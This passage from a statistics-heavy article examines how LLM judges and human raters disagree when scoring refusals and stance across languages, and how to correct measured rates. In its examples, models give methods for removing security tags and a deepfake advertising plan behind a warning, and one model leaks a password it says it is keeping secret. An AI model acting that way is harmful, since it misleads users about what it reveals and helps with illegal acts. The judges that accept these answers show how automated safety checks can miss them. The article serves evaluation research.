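| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | In Kiswahili, the judge found more refusals than the raters did |

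These discrepancy rates are a poor basis for ranking languages because the prompt sets differed. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets had none. The rates also don't show whether the judge counted too many or too few refusals. The raters found that it undercounted refusals in Farsi and overcounted them in Kiswahili. The two errors would add together in a comparison of those languages' refusal rates, even though neither language has an especially high discrepancy rate.

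The published counts for Japanese are detailed enough to calculate the signed errors. They cover 400 prompts per model, with each answer classified as a refusal, an acceptable non-refusal, or an unacceptable answer.

| | Refusals: raters | Refusals: judge | Signed error | Unacceptable: raters | Unacceptable: judge | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 38.0% | 16.8% | −21.3 | 20.3% | 10.3% | −10.0 |
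| **Model 2** | 56.0% | 37.5% | −18.5 | 7.5% | 2.8% | −4.8 |

All 218 of the judge's errors put an answer that the rater had marked as a refusal or as unacceptable into the middle class. The judge's sensitivity to refusals was 0.44 for one model and 0.67 for the other. If it had made no such errors in English, a model that refused equally often in both languages would have appeared to refuse about 20 points less often in Japanese, which is larger than many of the differences that multilingual studies are designed to detect.

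The Japanese raters could see the judge's labels and which model had written each answer. People who see a label are more likely to agree with it, so the judge may have made more errors than these counts show. In Korea, too, reading the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. Reconsidering may well have improved individual labels, but it also made them less useful for testing the judge.

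Vij and colleagues had run the exercise by February 2025. A current judge may do much better, so the figures are more useful for showing the ways a judge can fail than for estimating how often one will fail now.

### Why the judge and the raters disagreed

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped. When a user asked in French how to remove a security tag from a shirt, the model warned that this was illegal without the shop's permission and then described several methods. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. In Telugu, it accepted a step-by-step plan for an unauthorised deepfake advertisement because the plan ended with a short section on ethics.

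The judge gave such a warning too much weight, much as the scorer did with the closing concession in the German rent post.

The judge also made cruder mistakes. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the password secret. Its explanation slightly misquoted the refusal and left out the half of the sentence that contained the password.

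Refusals were harder to judge because the raters themselves had to decide what counted as one. The exercise defined the refusal rate as the share of answers in which the model *explicitly* refuses. But models often refused indirectly, especially in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where, according to Vij and colleagues, a flat "no" would be impolite. A Farsi answer might explain the issue at length before declining, or offer a legal alternative without declining. The Cantonese rater described answers that only advised the user against the plan as implicit refusals.

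The language teams seem to have defined refusal differently. The French team counted some answers as refusals even though they contained only a warning and harmless general information. The Mandarin team did not count an answer as a refusal when the model called an activity illegal and suggested a lawful method without declining outright. If both teams kept to these rules throughout, the refusal rates based on human ratings would differ between French and Mandarin even for identical answers. A rater guide for a multilingual study therefore needs examples of indirect refusals from every language, each labeled as counting or not counting as a refusal.

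The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt, which complicated validation. On one prompt set, 62% of the answers to Japanese prompts were in English. One model answered Telugu prompts in English over 75% of the time. The models rarely answered Cantonese prompts in Cantonese, and one of them answered half in English and 42% in Mandarin. A judge's error rate for "Telugu" may therefore be largely its error rate on English answers to Telugu prompts.

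When a model answers a prompt in a different language from the one it was asked in, a study can keep the answer, since the user would have received it. But the study should record the language of each answer and report the scorer's errors separately for answers that match the prompt's language and answers that don't. Otherwise, when a newer model answers properly in Telugu, the scorer will have to score a kind of answer that the validation barely covered.

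Garbled answers are easy to misclassify. Hallucinated or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the Telugu rater marked many answers as harmless only because they were unrelated to the prompt. The participants eventually added a "not applicable" label. In a stance study without such a label, gibberish will probably be labeled "neutral", making a model look more balanced in the languages it writes worst.

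### How often researchers check their judges

Validating the judge in every language is far from standard. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 survey of multilingual judging, examines 33 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. In two, they tested only whether the judge was consistent, and in eight, they did not test it against anything.

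The results look slightly worse in the survey's table of individual papers. Of the 23 papers with reference labels, 15 covered every language the judge worked in, three covered some, and two covered only English. The other three gave overall results without naming the languages. Two of the 15 papers with full coverage involved only one language, which made full coverage easier.

One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. English was convenient because human ratings already existed, but it was also the language where the judge was least likely to need checking. Three of the eight papers that did not check their judges at all used them on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

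Where researchers have checked, agreement between automated scorers and human raters has varied by language. Watts and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. When GPT-4 chose between two answers, average kappa was 0.49, with Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi among the worst. When it scored answers one at a time, as a stance scorer does, kappa fell to 0.31, and agreement was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which may explain part of these differences.

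The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Among other things, it asks whether they

- validated the judge in each language and said which languages they left out;
- had people evaluate at least part of the data in each language;
- gave statistical confidence estimates for each language;
- compared several judges, or used several together;
- allowed for disagreement and bias among the human raters;
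- documented how they chose the raters, along with the raters' language skills, expertise and pay.

No item requires a paper to report the direction of the judge's errors. A paper could meet every requirement by reporting a kappa for each language, and readers still wouldn't know whether those errors had inflated or hidden the difference between languages.

### When raters hold different standards

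Human raters' labels, treated as the truth so far, can also contain errors that differ by language. Suppose a model supports the rent cap in 60% of its answers in both English and German, and the scorer labels every answer correctly. The German raters are stricter and label a tenth of the supportive answers neutral. The validation will then show a "true" rate of 54% in German and a signed error of +6 points, even though the scorer made no mistakes. If the team uses these labels to correct its results, it will introduce a false difference between the languages.

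Individual raters use the same scale differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three people label the same 200 answers. Pairs of these raters agreed about as well as pairs of LLM judges, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 respectively. One rater used the middle of the scale more than the other two, apparently because they chose "neutral" when an answer hedged. In a study with one rater per language, a rater like this could make a model look more cautious in the language they rated. Vij and colleagues had only one rater for Farsi and one for Telugu, so some of the judge's apparent errors in those languages may be the raters' errors.

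The participants also found differences in how language teams judged answers. In one case, models gave similar answers in English and French about how someone might disable copyright protection. The English rater thought the answer too vague to be useful in practice, but the French rater did not. The participants attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences between raters could account for up to a fifth.

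Differences in how strictly raters score can be hard to tell apart from bias in the judge. In the study of African communities, five LLM judges scored stories for the Xichangana community of Mozambique 35 to 45 points higher than local raters did, on a scale of 0 to 100. The judges may well have missed things that any member of the community would notice. But each group rated only stories about its own community, so the Xichangana raters may also have been stricter than the others. The judges' scores correlated strongly with the raters' for Luo stories (0.82 to 0.89), but for AmaXhosa stories no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction. Both sets of stories were in English, so a judge does not necessarily work equally well for two groups of readers in the same language.

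#### Raters who read both languages

Bilingual raters offer the most direct check. The team has a set of posts translated in both directions and gives each language's regular raters the version in their language. One or more bilingual raters label both versions, in mixed order and preferably weeks apart, so that they don't just repeat their first label from memory.

Suppose the English raters find support in 120 of 200 posts, and the German raters find it in 108. If the bilingual raters find about 120 in both versions, the translations are probably sound and the German raters are stricter. If the bilingual raters also find only 108 in German, the translations have lost some support or the German wording reads as less supportive. A stricter guide for the raters would not fix either problem.

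This reasoning assumes that bilingual raters apply the same standard in both languages and that ordinary readers understand the texts as bilingual raters do. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a bilingual rater who has lived in Britain for twenty years may read a German concession as an English reader would. It helps to recruit some bilingual raters who grew up with one language and others who grew up with the other, and to compare the two groups' labels.

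Raters can also label some of the study's original answers in both languages. These answers are not translations of each other, so the true rates may differ between languages, but the same people will have judged both sets.

#### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they ask people in different countries to rate themselves. Of two people with the same political influence, one may call it "some" and the other "a lot". In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people that all respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico. The order reversed when the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the vignettes.

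For stance scoring, the vignettes would be fixed example answers. A team could write four posts about rent caps:

- **A** supports the cap and mentions no drawback.
- **B** adds a drawback in its last line.
- **C** gives a quarter of its length to drawbacks.
- **D** gives them half.

Suppose the English raters label A, B and C as support, and the German raters label only A and B as support. The German raters are using a stricter standard, so a German post like C will count as neutral when its English equivalent counts as support.

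This is harder to correct than to detect, because if the German raters call both C and D neutral, a real post they label "neutral" could resemble either one. The team must either use a finer scale or ask the raters to place each real post between two vignettes. It can then report, for both languages, the share of posts at least as supportive as C.

The method assumes *response consistency*, which means that raters use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for real answers. This fails if they recognise the vignettes as a test and rate them more carefully, so the team should mix the vignettes in with the real answers and make the two look alike. The method also assumes *vignette equivalence*, which means that a vignette expresses the same stance in every language, even if raters differ in where they divide one rating from the next. If a translator turns a mild drawback into a serious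 one, this assumption fails and the raters in that language will look stricter than they are. Bilingual readers can check for such shifts before rating starts.

A survey may have hundreds of respondents in each country, but a stance study may have only two raters per language. Vignettes then show how those two people use the scale, and little about how readers of that language would use it in general. That is still enough to avoid mistaking one rater's habits for a property of the model. If the team also wants to train raters with vignettes, it needs a separate set, because raters who have discussed the correct label for a vignette will no longer show where they would have placed it themselves.

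## Correcting each language with the scorer's error rates

Once human raters have measured a scorer's sensitivity and specificity in a language, a team can use them to estimate the true rate from the measured one. The method comes from medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment now called the Rogan–Gladen correction.

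### Solving for the true rate

The correction is the measured-rate formula solved for prevalence. Gathering the terms that contain prevalence gives

measured rate = J × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

where J is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The last term is the rate the scorer would report if no answer truly had the label. J is the amount by which the measured rate rises for each point of true prevalence. Rearranging gives

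estimated prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

Take the scorer that missed much of the Polish support. Its specificity was 0.95 in both languages, its sensitivity was 0.95 in English and 0.70 in Polish, and its measured support rates were 32.0% and 27.75%. With each language's own error rates, the corrected figures are

- English: (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 30%
- Polish: (0.2775 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.65 = 35%

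These are the true rates, so the measured difference of −4.25 points becomes +5.

Suppose the team validated the scorer only in English and used the English error rates for both languages, which is known as *shared calibration*. The Polish estimate is then 0.2275 / 0.90, or about 25.3%, and the correction moves the estimated difference further from the true one, from −4.25 to about −4.7 points.

Some researchers already correct LLM judges this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. For pairs that included a human reviewer, the raw rate of similar comments was about 5% to 8%, which the formula lowers to roughly 2% to 6%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was about 20%, and the correction changed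 it by less than a point because the judge's false positives and misses nearly cancel at that rate. The paper reports the raw and corrected figures side by side.

### The error rates have to fit the answers

The correction assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on the answers being corrected as on the calibration sample, but the share of supporting answers can differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated calibration samples in which between 25% and 75% of items were positive and used them to correct a set with 50%. The estimates stayed unbiased across that range. A team could therefore reuse the error rates for a model with different opinions, as long as the scorer has the same error rates on that model's answers.

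That condition can easily fail. Lee and colleagues note that length, style and prompt type could change a judge's errors, and hedging could too. Suppose the scorer detects 90% of outright support and 50% of hedged support in Polish, and its sensitivity of 0.70 comes from a calibration sample with equal amounts of each. A newer model also supports the policy in 35% of its Polish answers, but three quarters of those supportive answers are hedged. The scorer's sensitivity to them is 0.60, so the measured rate is 24.25%, and the correction gives 29.6% instead of 35%.

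The Japanese refusals published by Vij and colleagues show a similar problem in real data. Their judge caught 44% of one model's refusals and 67% of the other's, with no false positives. Correcting the first model's measured refusal rate of 16.8% with the second model's sensitivity would give about 25%, but the raters put it at 38%. Both models were answering in Japanese, so a calibration sample in the right language can still give the wrong correction if it comes from a different model.

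This is another reason to draw the calibration sample at random from the study's own answers, separately for each language and model. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, follow the same principle at Pinterest, where an LLM estimates how often users see forbidden content. They draw their validation items from the same probability sample as the measurement. Widely viewed or risky items may be harder to label than others, and a test set chosen for convenience would then give the wrong error rates.

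### How precise is a corrected rate?

A corrected rate inherits uncertainty from three estimates. Let p be the measured rate among n scored answers, and let θ be the corrected prevalence. Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ answers that truly have the label and m₀ that truly lack it. If the calibration sample is separate from the scored answers, then approximately

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

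Dividing the variance by J² makes the corrected rate less precise when the scorer is weak. With a J of 0.90, each point of standard error in the measured rate becomes 1.1 points in the corrected rate. With a J of 0.65 it becomes 1.5 points, and with a J of 0.10 it becomes 10.

Suppose that for each language the team has 2,000 scored answers, plus 100 positives and 100 negatives labelled by humans. The last column comes from adding the variances of the two corrected rates.

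| Error rates used | English | Polish | Polish minus English, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw rates) | 32.0% | 27.75% | −4.25 ± 2.8 points |
| English rates for both | 30.0% | 25.3% | −4.7 ± 3.2 points |
| Each language's own | 30.0% | 35.0% | +5.0 ± 8.3 points |

The first two rows look conclusive but have the wrong sign. The last row has the right sign, but its interval runs from −3.3 to +13.3, so the team can't conclude that the model supports the policy more in Polish, although it does. After correction, the estimate no longer shows a shortfall in Polish support, and a true shortfall as large as the measured 4.25 points is hard to reconcile with the data.

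Scoring more answers would help very little. Even an unlimited number would only shrink the interval from ±8.3 to ±7.4, because about four fifths of the variance comes from the 400 human labels. Ignoring the variance from the labels would give an interval of ±3.8, which excludes zero but is too narrow. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the same error in Covid antibody surveys that treat a test's estimated accuracy as known.

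The formula can also treat an error rate as certain when the sample is small. If raters find 25 refusals and the scorer caught all of them, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the sensitivity term is zero, even though it might miss others. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each error-rate count, which turns 25 out of 25 into 26 out of 27. Crayton used a Bayesian calculation that keeps some uncertainty even where the audit found no misses. The very wide interval around the corrected difference includes this uncertainty, and the calculation put the probability of a positive difference at 68.5%.

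In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 scored items and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at the few rates where false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled. The team also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often six chatbots won head-to-head votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. Their intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of random splits, but were wide, at roughly ±9 to ±13 points for a single model.

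### When correcting makes things worse

Correction removes a systematic error but adds a random one, which can be larger. In the earlier example, the scorer had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both languages, which shrank a true difference of 10 points to 8. With 2,000 scored answers per language, the uncorrected difference would typically be off by about 2.5 points. Correcting each language with error rates estimated from its own 100 positives and 100 negatives would remove the bias but raise the typical error to about 4.4 points.

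Lee and colleagues found the same thing when they ranked the six chatbots. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates matched the full human ranking in none of 100 random splits, and the corrected rates matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1, a better judge for this purpose, the raw rates matched it in 86 splits, and correction lowered that to 46. When the team used 40% of the data for calibration instead of 10%, correction helped with GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of matching splits from 61 to 75.

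There is also an obvious alternative, which is to ignore the scorer and use the share of human labels that say "support". If raters label a random 200 answers in each language of the Polish example, the 95% intervals for the two methods are:

| | Corrected scorer | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | ±4.1 points | ±6.4 points |
| **Polish** | ±7.5 points | ±6.6 points |

In English, the 2,000 scored answers add a lot of information, but in Polish the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a correction using the Polish scorer's sensitivity and specificity would be less precise than the same number of randomly drawn human labels at any prevalence, even with unlimited scored answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise.

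None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for the chatbot examined, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. A multilingual team could easily find that its scorer meets the condition, and so is worth correcting, in English but not in Polish. With prediction-powered inference, which starts from a random sample of human labels, the team doesn't have to decide whether to correct the scorer in each language.

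### Dividing the labels between positives and negatives

The variance formula also shows which labels are worth most. False positives come from the answers without the label, so when a label is rare, nearly all the uncertainty about the scorer comes from its specificity. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate scorer, the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-negative rate)

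In the earlier example, the model refuses 10% of requests, and a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 gives a measured rate of 12.5%. The formula gives 7 × √0.25, or 3.5 non-refusals for every refusal in the labeled set. With 200 labels and plenty of scored answers, labeling 44 refusals and 156 other answers gives an interval of ±4.4 points, compared with ±5.2 for an even split. An even split would need about 280 labels to match that.

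In the Polish example, the formula calls for 64 positives and 136 negatives in English and an almost even split in Polish, which only reduces the uncertainty from ±8.3 to ±8.2.

Applying the rule requires rough estimates of the error rates, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. Ten answers are too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 5% reliably, so the pilot can easily lead to a poor split. The team also doesn't know which answers are truly refusals until a rater has read them, so it has to oversample the answers that the scorer marks as refusals and weight the results accordingly.

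### Borrowing error rates from another language

Shared calibration requires fewer labels. A team that has validated its scorer in English could add nine languages without hiring another rater. When the error rates are equal across languages, sharing is also the most precise method. In the example with 0.90 throughout, it removes the bias and typically misses the true difference by 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 for separate calibration.

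The trouble lies in what sharing does to the subtraction. Both languages have the same specificity in the formula, so it cancels, leaving

corrected difference = measured difference / J

J is less than 1 for any imperfect scorer, so sharing error rates across languages always enlarges the measured difference. Sharing cannot reverse the sign as long as J is positive. If unequal errors have already turned a positive difference into a negative one, sharing makes the negative difference larger.

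Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The test compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rather than two languages. The LLM judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. For shared calibration, Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

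| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |

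In biology, both judges scored the weaker model higher, and sharing one calibration between the models made its apparent lead 1.9 to 2.6 times as large. The resulting intervals were far from zero in the weaker model's favor. Separate calibration removed this false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide, because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's good reasoning from its bad (J = 0.09).

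The algebra also applies to languages, because it doesn't depend on what distinguishes the two groups. The size of the problem may be different, though, because the judge's accuracy may differ more or less between two languages than it did between these two models.

#### Checking J in both groups

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be reasonably high in both groups, and the difference between the two Js should be close to zero, with an interval to show how well the data establish this. Biology failed both checks, because Mistral Large's J was only 0.38 on Qwen's answers and the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

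Passing the second check is only weak evidence that error rates can be shared. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet sharing error rates still produced a confident difference between two models that were practically tied. The check is also easy to pass with a small sample. If the Polish sensitivity were 0.85 instead of 0.70, with everything else unchanged and 100 positives and 100 negatives per language, the difference in J would be −0.10 ± 0.10, and the interval would include zero about half the time. Using the English error rates would still put a Polish rate of 35% almost four points too low.

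J can also be identical in two languages whose error rates are not. Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why. If a team corrects Polish with English error rates, then

error in the Polish rate = [ prevalence × (Polish Se − English Se) − (1 − prevalence) × (Polish Sp − English Sp) ] / English J

Suppose the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 in English, and the reverse in Polish. J is 0.80 in both languages, yet correcting the Polish scores with the English error rates gives an estimate 12.5 points too low at any prevalence. Engineering came close to this case. The difference in J was −0.10, with an interval that included zero, but specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers, with an interval from 7 to 25. Sharing error rates turned a true difference of 1.2 points into 20.8. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as Fiedler's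 data allow, instead of relying on the difference in J alone.

These checks require human labels from every language, so they undo much of the labeling that sharing error rates was meant to save. The same labels could be used to correct each language separately. Sharing therefore makes sense mainly for later studies, after a team has established that the scorer makes similar errors across the same languages on similar models.

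#### Ratios instead of differences

Scoring errors that distort the difference between two rates can leave their ratio nearly unchanged. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measures how often models that read images and text give answers in line with a government's position, and estimates an effect of language. Its judge produced at most 1.5% false positives but missed many state-aligned answers. Each measured rate is therefore roughly the true rate times the judge's sensitivity, the share of state-aligned answers it detects. If the sensitivity is the same in two conditions, it cancels from the ratio of their rates, and nearly cancels from the odds ratios that the study reports.

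For the language effect, this argument holds only if the judge misses the same share of state-aligned answers in each language. If it detects 90% of them in one language and 60% in another, the measured rates will differ by a factor of 1.5 even when the true rates are equal. The validation found that sensitivity was the judge's main weakness, so the assumption of equal sensitivity is worth testing in each language.

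### Correcting several labels at once

With more than two labels, the team solves one equation per label. Take the earlier invented scorer for support, neutral and oppose, and suppose that it measures 39% support, 24% neutral and 37% opposition in Polish. Its confusion matrix gives

- 0.90 × support + 0.15 × neutral = 39
- 0.10 × support + 0.80 × neutral + 0.10 × oppose = 24
- 0.05 × neutral + 0.90 × oppose = 37

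The solution is 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% opposition. In matrix terms, the team multiplies the measured shares by the inverse of a confusion matrix that has one column per true label. The corrected shares also give a corrected average score.

Using all three labels can matter even to a team that only wants the support rate. Merging neutral and opposed answers gave this scorer a specificity of 0.90 in English and 0.95 in Polish, even though its confusion matrix was the same in both. If the team merges the labels and applies the English error rates, the Polish estimate is 0.29 / 0.80, or about 36%, whereas solving the three equations gives the true 40%.

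The corrected shares become unstable when the scorer assigns labels at nearly the same rates to answers from two true categories. Suppose it labels 60% of truly "only pro" answers "only pro" and 40% "mostly pro", and does the reverse for truly "mostly pro" answers. In a sample of 500 answers from these two categories, the measured share of "only pro" is uncertain by about ±4.4 points. Correction divides that uncertainty by 0.20, the difference between the two rates, so the corrected share is uncertain by about ±22 points even if the error rates are known exactly. If the rates were identical for both categories, the confusion matrix would have no inverse, and the data could not determine the split between them.

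The number of error rates grows quickly as well. Two labels need two rates per language, and the six IssueBench labels need 30. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-step scale, with 1,000 scored papers and 200 labelled ones. Averaged over ten runs, the results for the two middle labels were:

| Label | True number | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak reject** | 300 | 322 | 280 |
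| **Weak accept** | 250 | 312 | 265 |

Correction removed most of the error in the "weak accept" count but almost none in the "weak reject" count. The standard errors imply that a corrected count would vary by about 37 papers from run to run, while the raw counts vary by 11 or less. A study has only one run, so the raw count would often be the better estimate for "weak reject".

Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels, or assuming that the judge's errors are only between neighbouring steps. Merging "only pro" and "mostly pro" would remove the instability in the example. But if the scorer labels some "mostly pro" answers neutral, as it did with the German rent post, and rarely does this with "only pro" answers, its sensitivity for the merged label will depend on the mix of the two. The merged rates then have to be estimated from answers with the same mix as the study's.

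### Impossible estimates and silent scorers

The formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the measured rate is lower than the false-positive rate. The earlier scorer catches 90% of refusals and has a specificity of 0.99 in English and 0.96 in Polish. If a model refuses 3% of English requests, the measured rate is about 3.7%. This is below the Polish false-positive rate of 4%, so correcting it with the Polish error rates gives −0.4%.

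The notes to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a calculator for veterinary surveys, explain that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. This may happen by chance, or because the error rates were measured on different answers, as they were here. Lee and colleagues' code replaces impossible values with 0 or 1, which is a sensible limit for a published rate. The team should still report the original value, because replacing it hides a possible mismatch and can change the difference between two languages.

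Rare labels are the hardest to correct. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all measured positives wrong, as Dobi and colleagues point out. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, describes three problems with the correction at such rates: estimates get cut off at zero, the intervals are too narrow, and uncertainty about specificity outweighs all other sources of uncertainty. The study therefore corrects only within a preselected group of reports where cases are common. The problem is milder for refusals at 4%, but estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within half a point still takes about 1,500 answers that raters have confirmed are not refusals.

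Dobi and colleagues leave their daily figures uncorrected until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or until the labelling bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The second condition matters more when comparing languages, because a bias that is small relative to each language's rate can be large relative to the difference between them.

The correction cannot produce a positive estimate from a measured rate of zero, because the numerator of the formula is then specificity minus 1, which is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders and the automatic check meant to flag its failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

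A count of zero can be informative if the scorer's detection rate is known. If a scorer is known to catch 80% of refusals and finds none in 2,000 answers, the true rate is probably below 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues could not draw a similar conclusion, because the check had caught none of the known defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and never used those notes. A stance study could lose a label in the same way, for instance if its code recognises the word "refusal" in the judge's output but not the Polish word for it. If a label never appears in one language, that is a reason to read some answers before calculating anything.

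When J is zero, the measured rate gives no information about the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a measure is equally likely to come out positive for true cases and for everyone else. When J is close to zero, small changes in the assumed error rates can greatly change the corrected rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a measured rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.20 imply a true rate of 50% if specificity is 1, but 33% if it is 0.95.

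### Keeping the estimates within bounds

A team can estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together instead of calculating the error rates first and inserting them into a formula. *Maximum likelihood* estimation finds the values that make all the observed labels most probable, including those on answers that only the scorer has labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this method for LLM judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The estimated prevalence cannot fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

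The method also uses information that the Rogan–Gladen correction discards. If raters find support in 70 of 200 randomly chosen Polish answers, that is direct evidence about the prevalence, but the correction uses those answers only to estimate error rates. The extra information helps only if the calibration sample is random. If the team deliberately collected 100 positives and 100 negatives, it set the share of positives itself, and treating that share as evidence about the model would pull the estimate towards 50%.

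Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on the error rates. They use the human-labelled answers to calculate 75% intervals for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then allow only values inside those intervals. This stops a small sample from producing extreme estimates. The limits also introduce some bias, since a 75% interval will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time.

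On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without them. A version that estimated separate error rates for answers the judge was more or less confident about lowered it by up to about 30%. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce. Even a 30% reduction in mean squared error shrinks a typical error by only about 16%, so an interval of ±8.3 points would become roughly ±7.

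Shen and colleagues tested only two-way labels and did not compare languages. For a multilingual study, the source of the limits matters more than the choice of algorithm. Limits from a few dozen Polish answers will be wide, so the method will help little. Limits from a large English sample would be narrow, but they would apply English error rates to the Polish answers, and scoring more answers would not remove the resulting bias.

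## Correcting with a random sample of human labels

When raters label a random sample of answers in each language, a team can estimate the scorer's signed error directly and subtract it, without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023, though survey statisticians had long used similar methods.

### Subtracting the average error

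Code each label as 1 for support and 0 for anything else. For each language, the estimate is then

PPI estimate = scorer's rate over all answers + average of (human label − scorer label) over the labelled sample

The second term is the signed error with its sign reversed. A missed supporting answer adds 1 to the sum, a false positive subtracts 1, and a correct label adds nothing.

In a random sample of 200 English answers, the scorer that missed much of the Polish support will on average miss 3 supporting answers and wrongly count 7 others as supporting. Support is therefore 2 points lower in the human labels than in the scorer's, and the correction lowers the measured 32% to 30%. In 200 Polish answers, the scorer will on average miss 21 and wrongly count 6.5, so support is 7.25 points higher in the human labels, and the correction raises 27.75% to 35%. After correction, Polish support is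 5 points higher than English support, which is the true difference.

This method handles differential misclassification by correcting each language separately, whatever the cause of the errors. If a newer model hedges more in Polish, the scorer will miss more of the answers in that model's random sample, and the correction will be larger. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails in that case if its error rates come from an older model.

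The correction works only if the sample is random within each language. If the Polish rater skips long, hedged answers, the sample will contain too few of the scorer's misses and the correction will be too small. The team also can't pool the two samples, because adding the average correction of about +2.6 points to both rates would leave the measured difference at −4.25.

The same formula corrects an average score or the share of each label on a longer scale. It needs only the human and scorer labels for the sampled answers, while the matrix method needs a separate error rate for each pair of labels. It can still produce a negative share for a rare label.

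### What the scorer adds to 200 human labels

Suppose the team has 200 labelled answers and 2,000 other scored answers in each language. (Whether the scorer's rate covers all 2,200 or only the 2,000 makes little difference, and these figures use the 2,000.) The variance of the PPI estimate is

measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / scored answers + (share mislabelled − b²) / labelled answers

where b is the signed error. The scorer mislabels 5% of the English answers and 13.75% of the Polish ones. The 95% intervals, in percentage points, are as follows. The last column gives a refinement called PPI++.

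| | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | ±6.4 | ±3.7 | ±3.4 |
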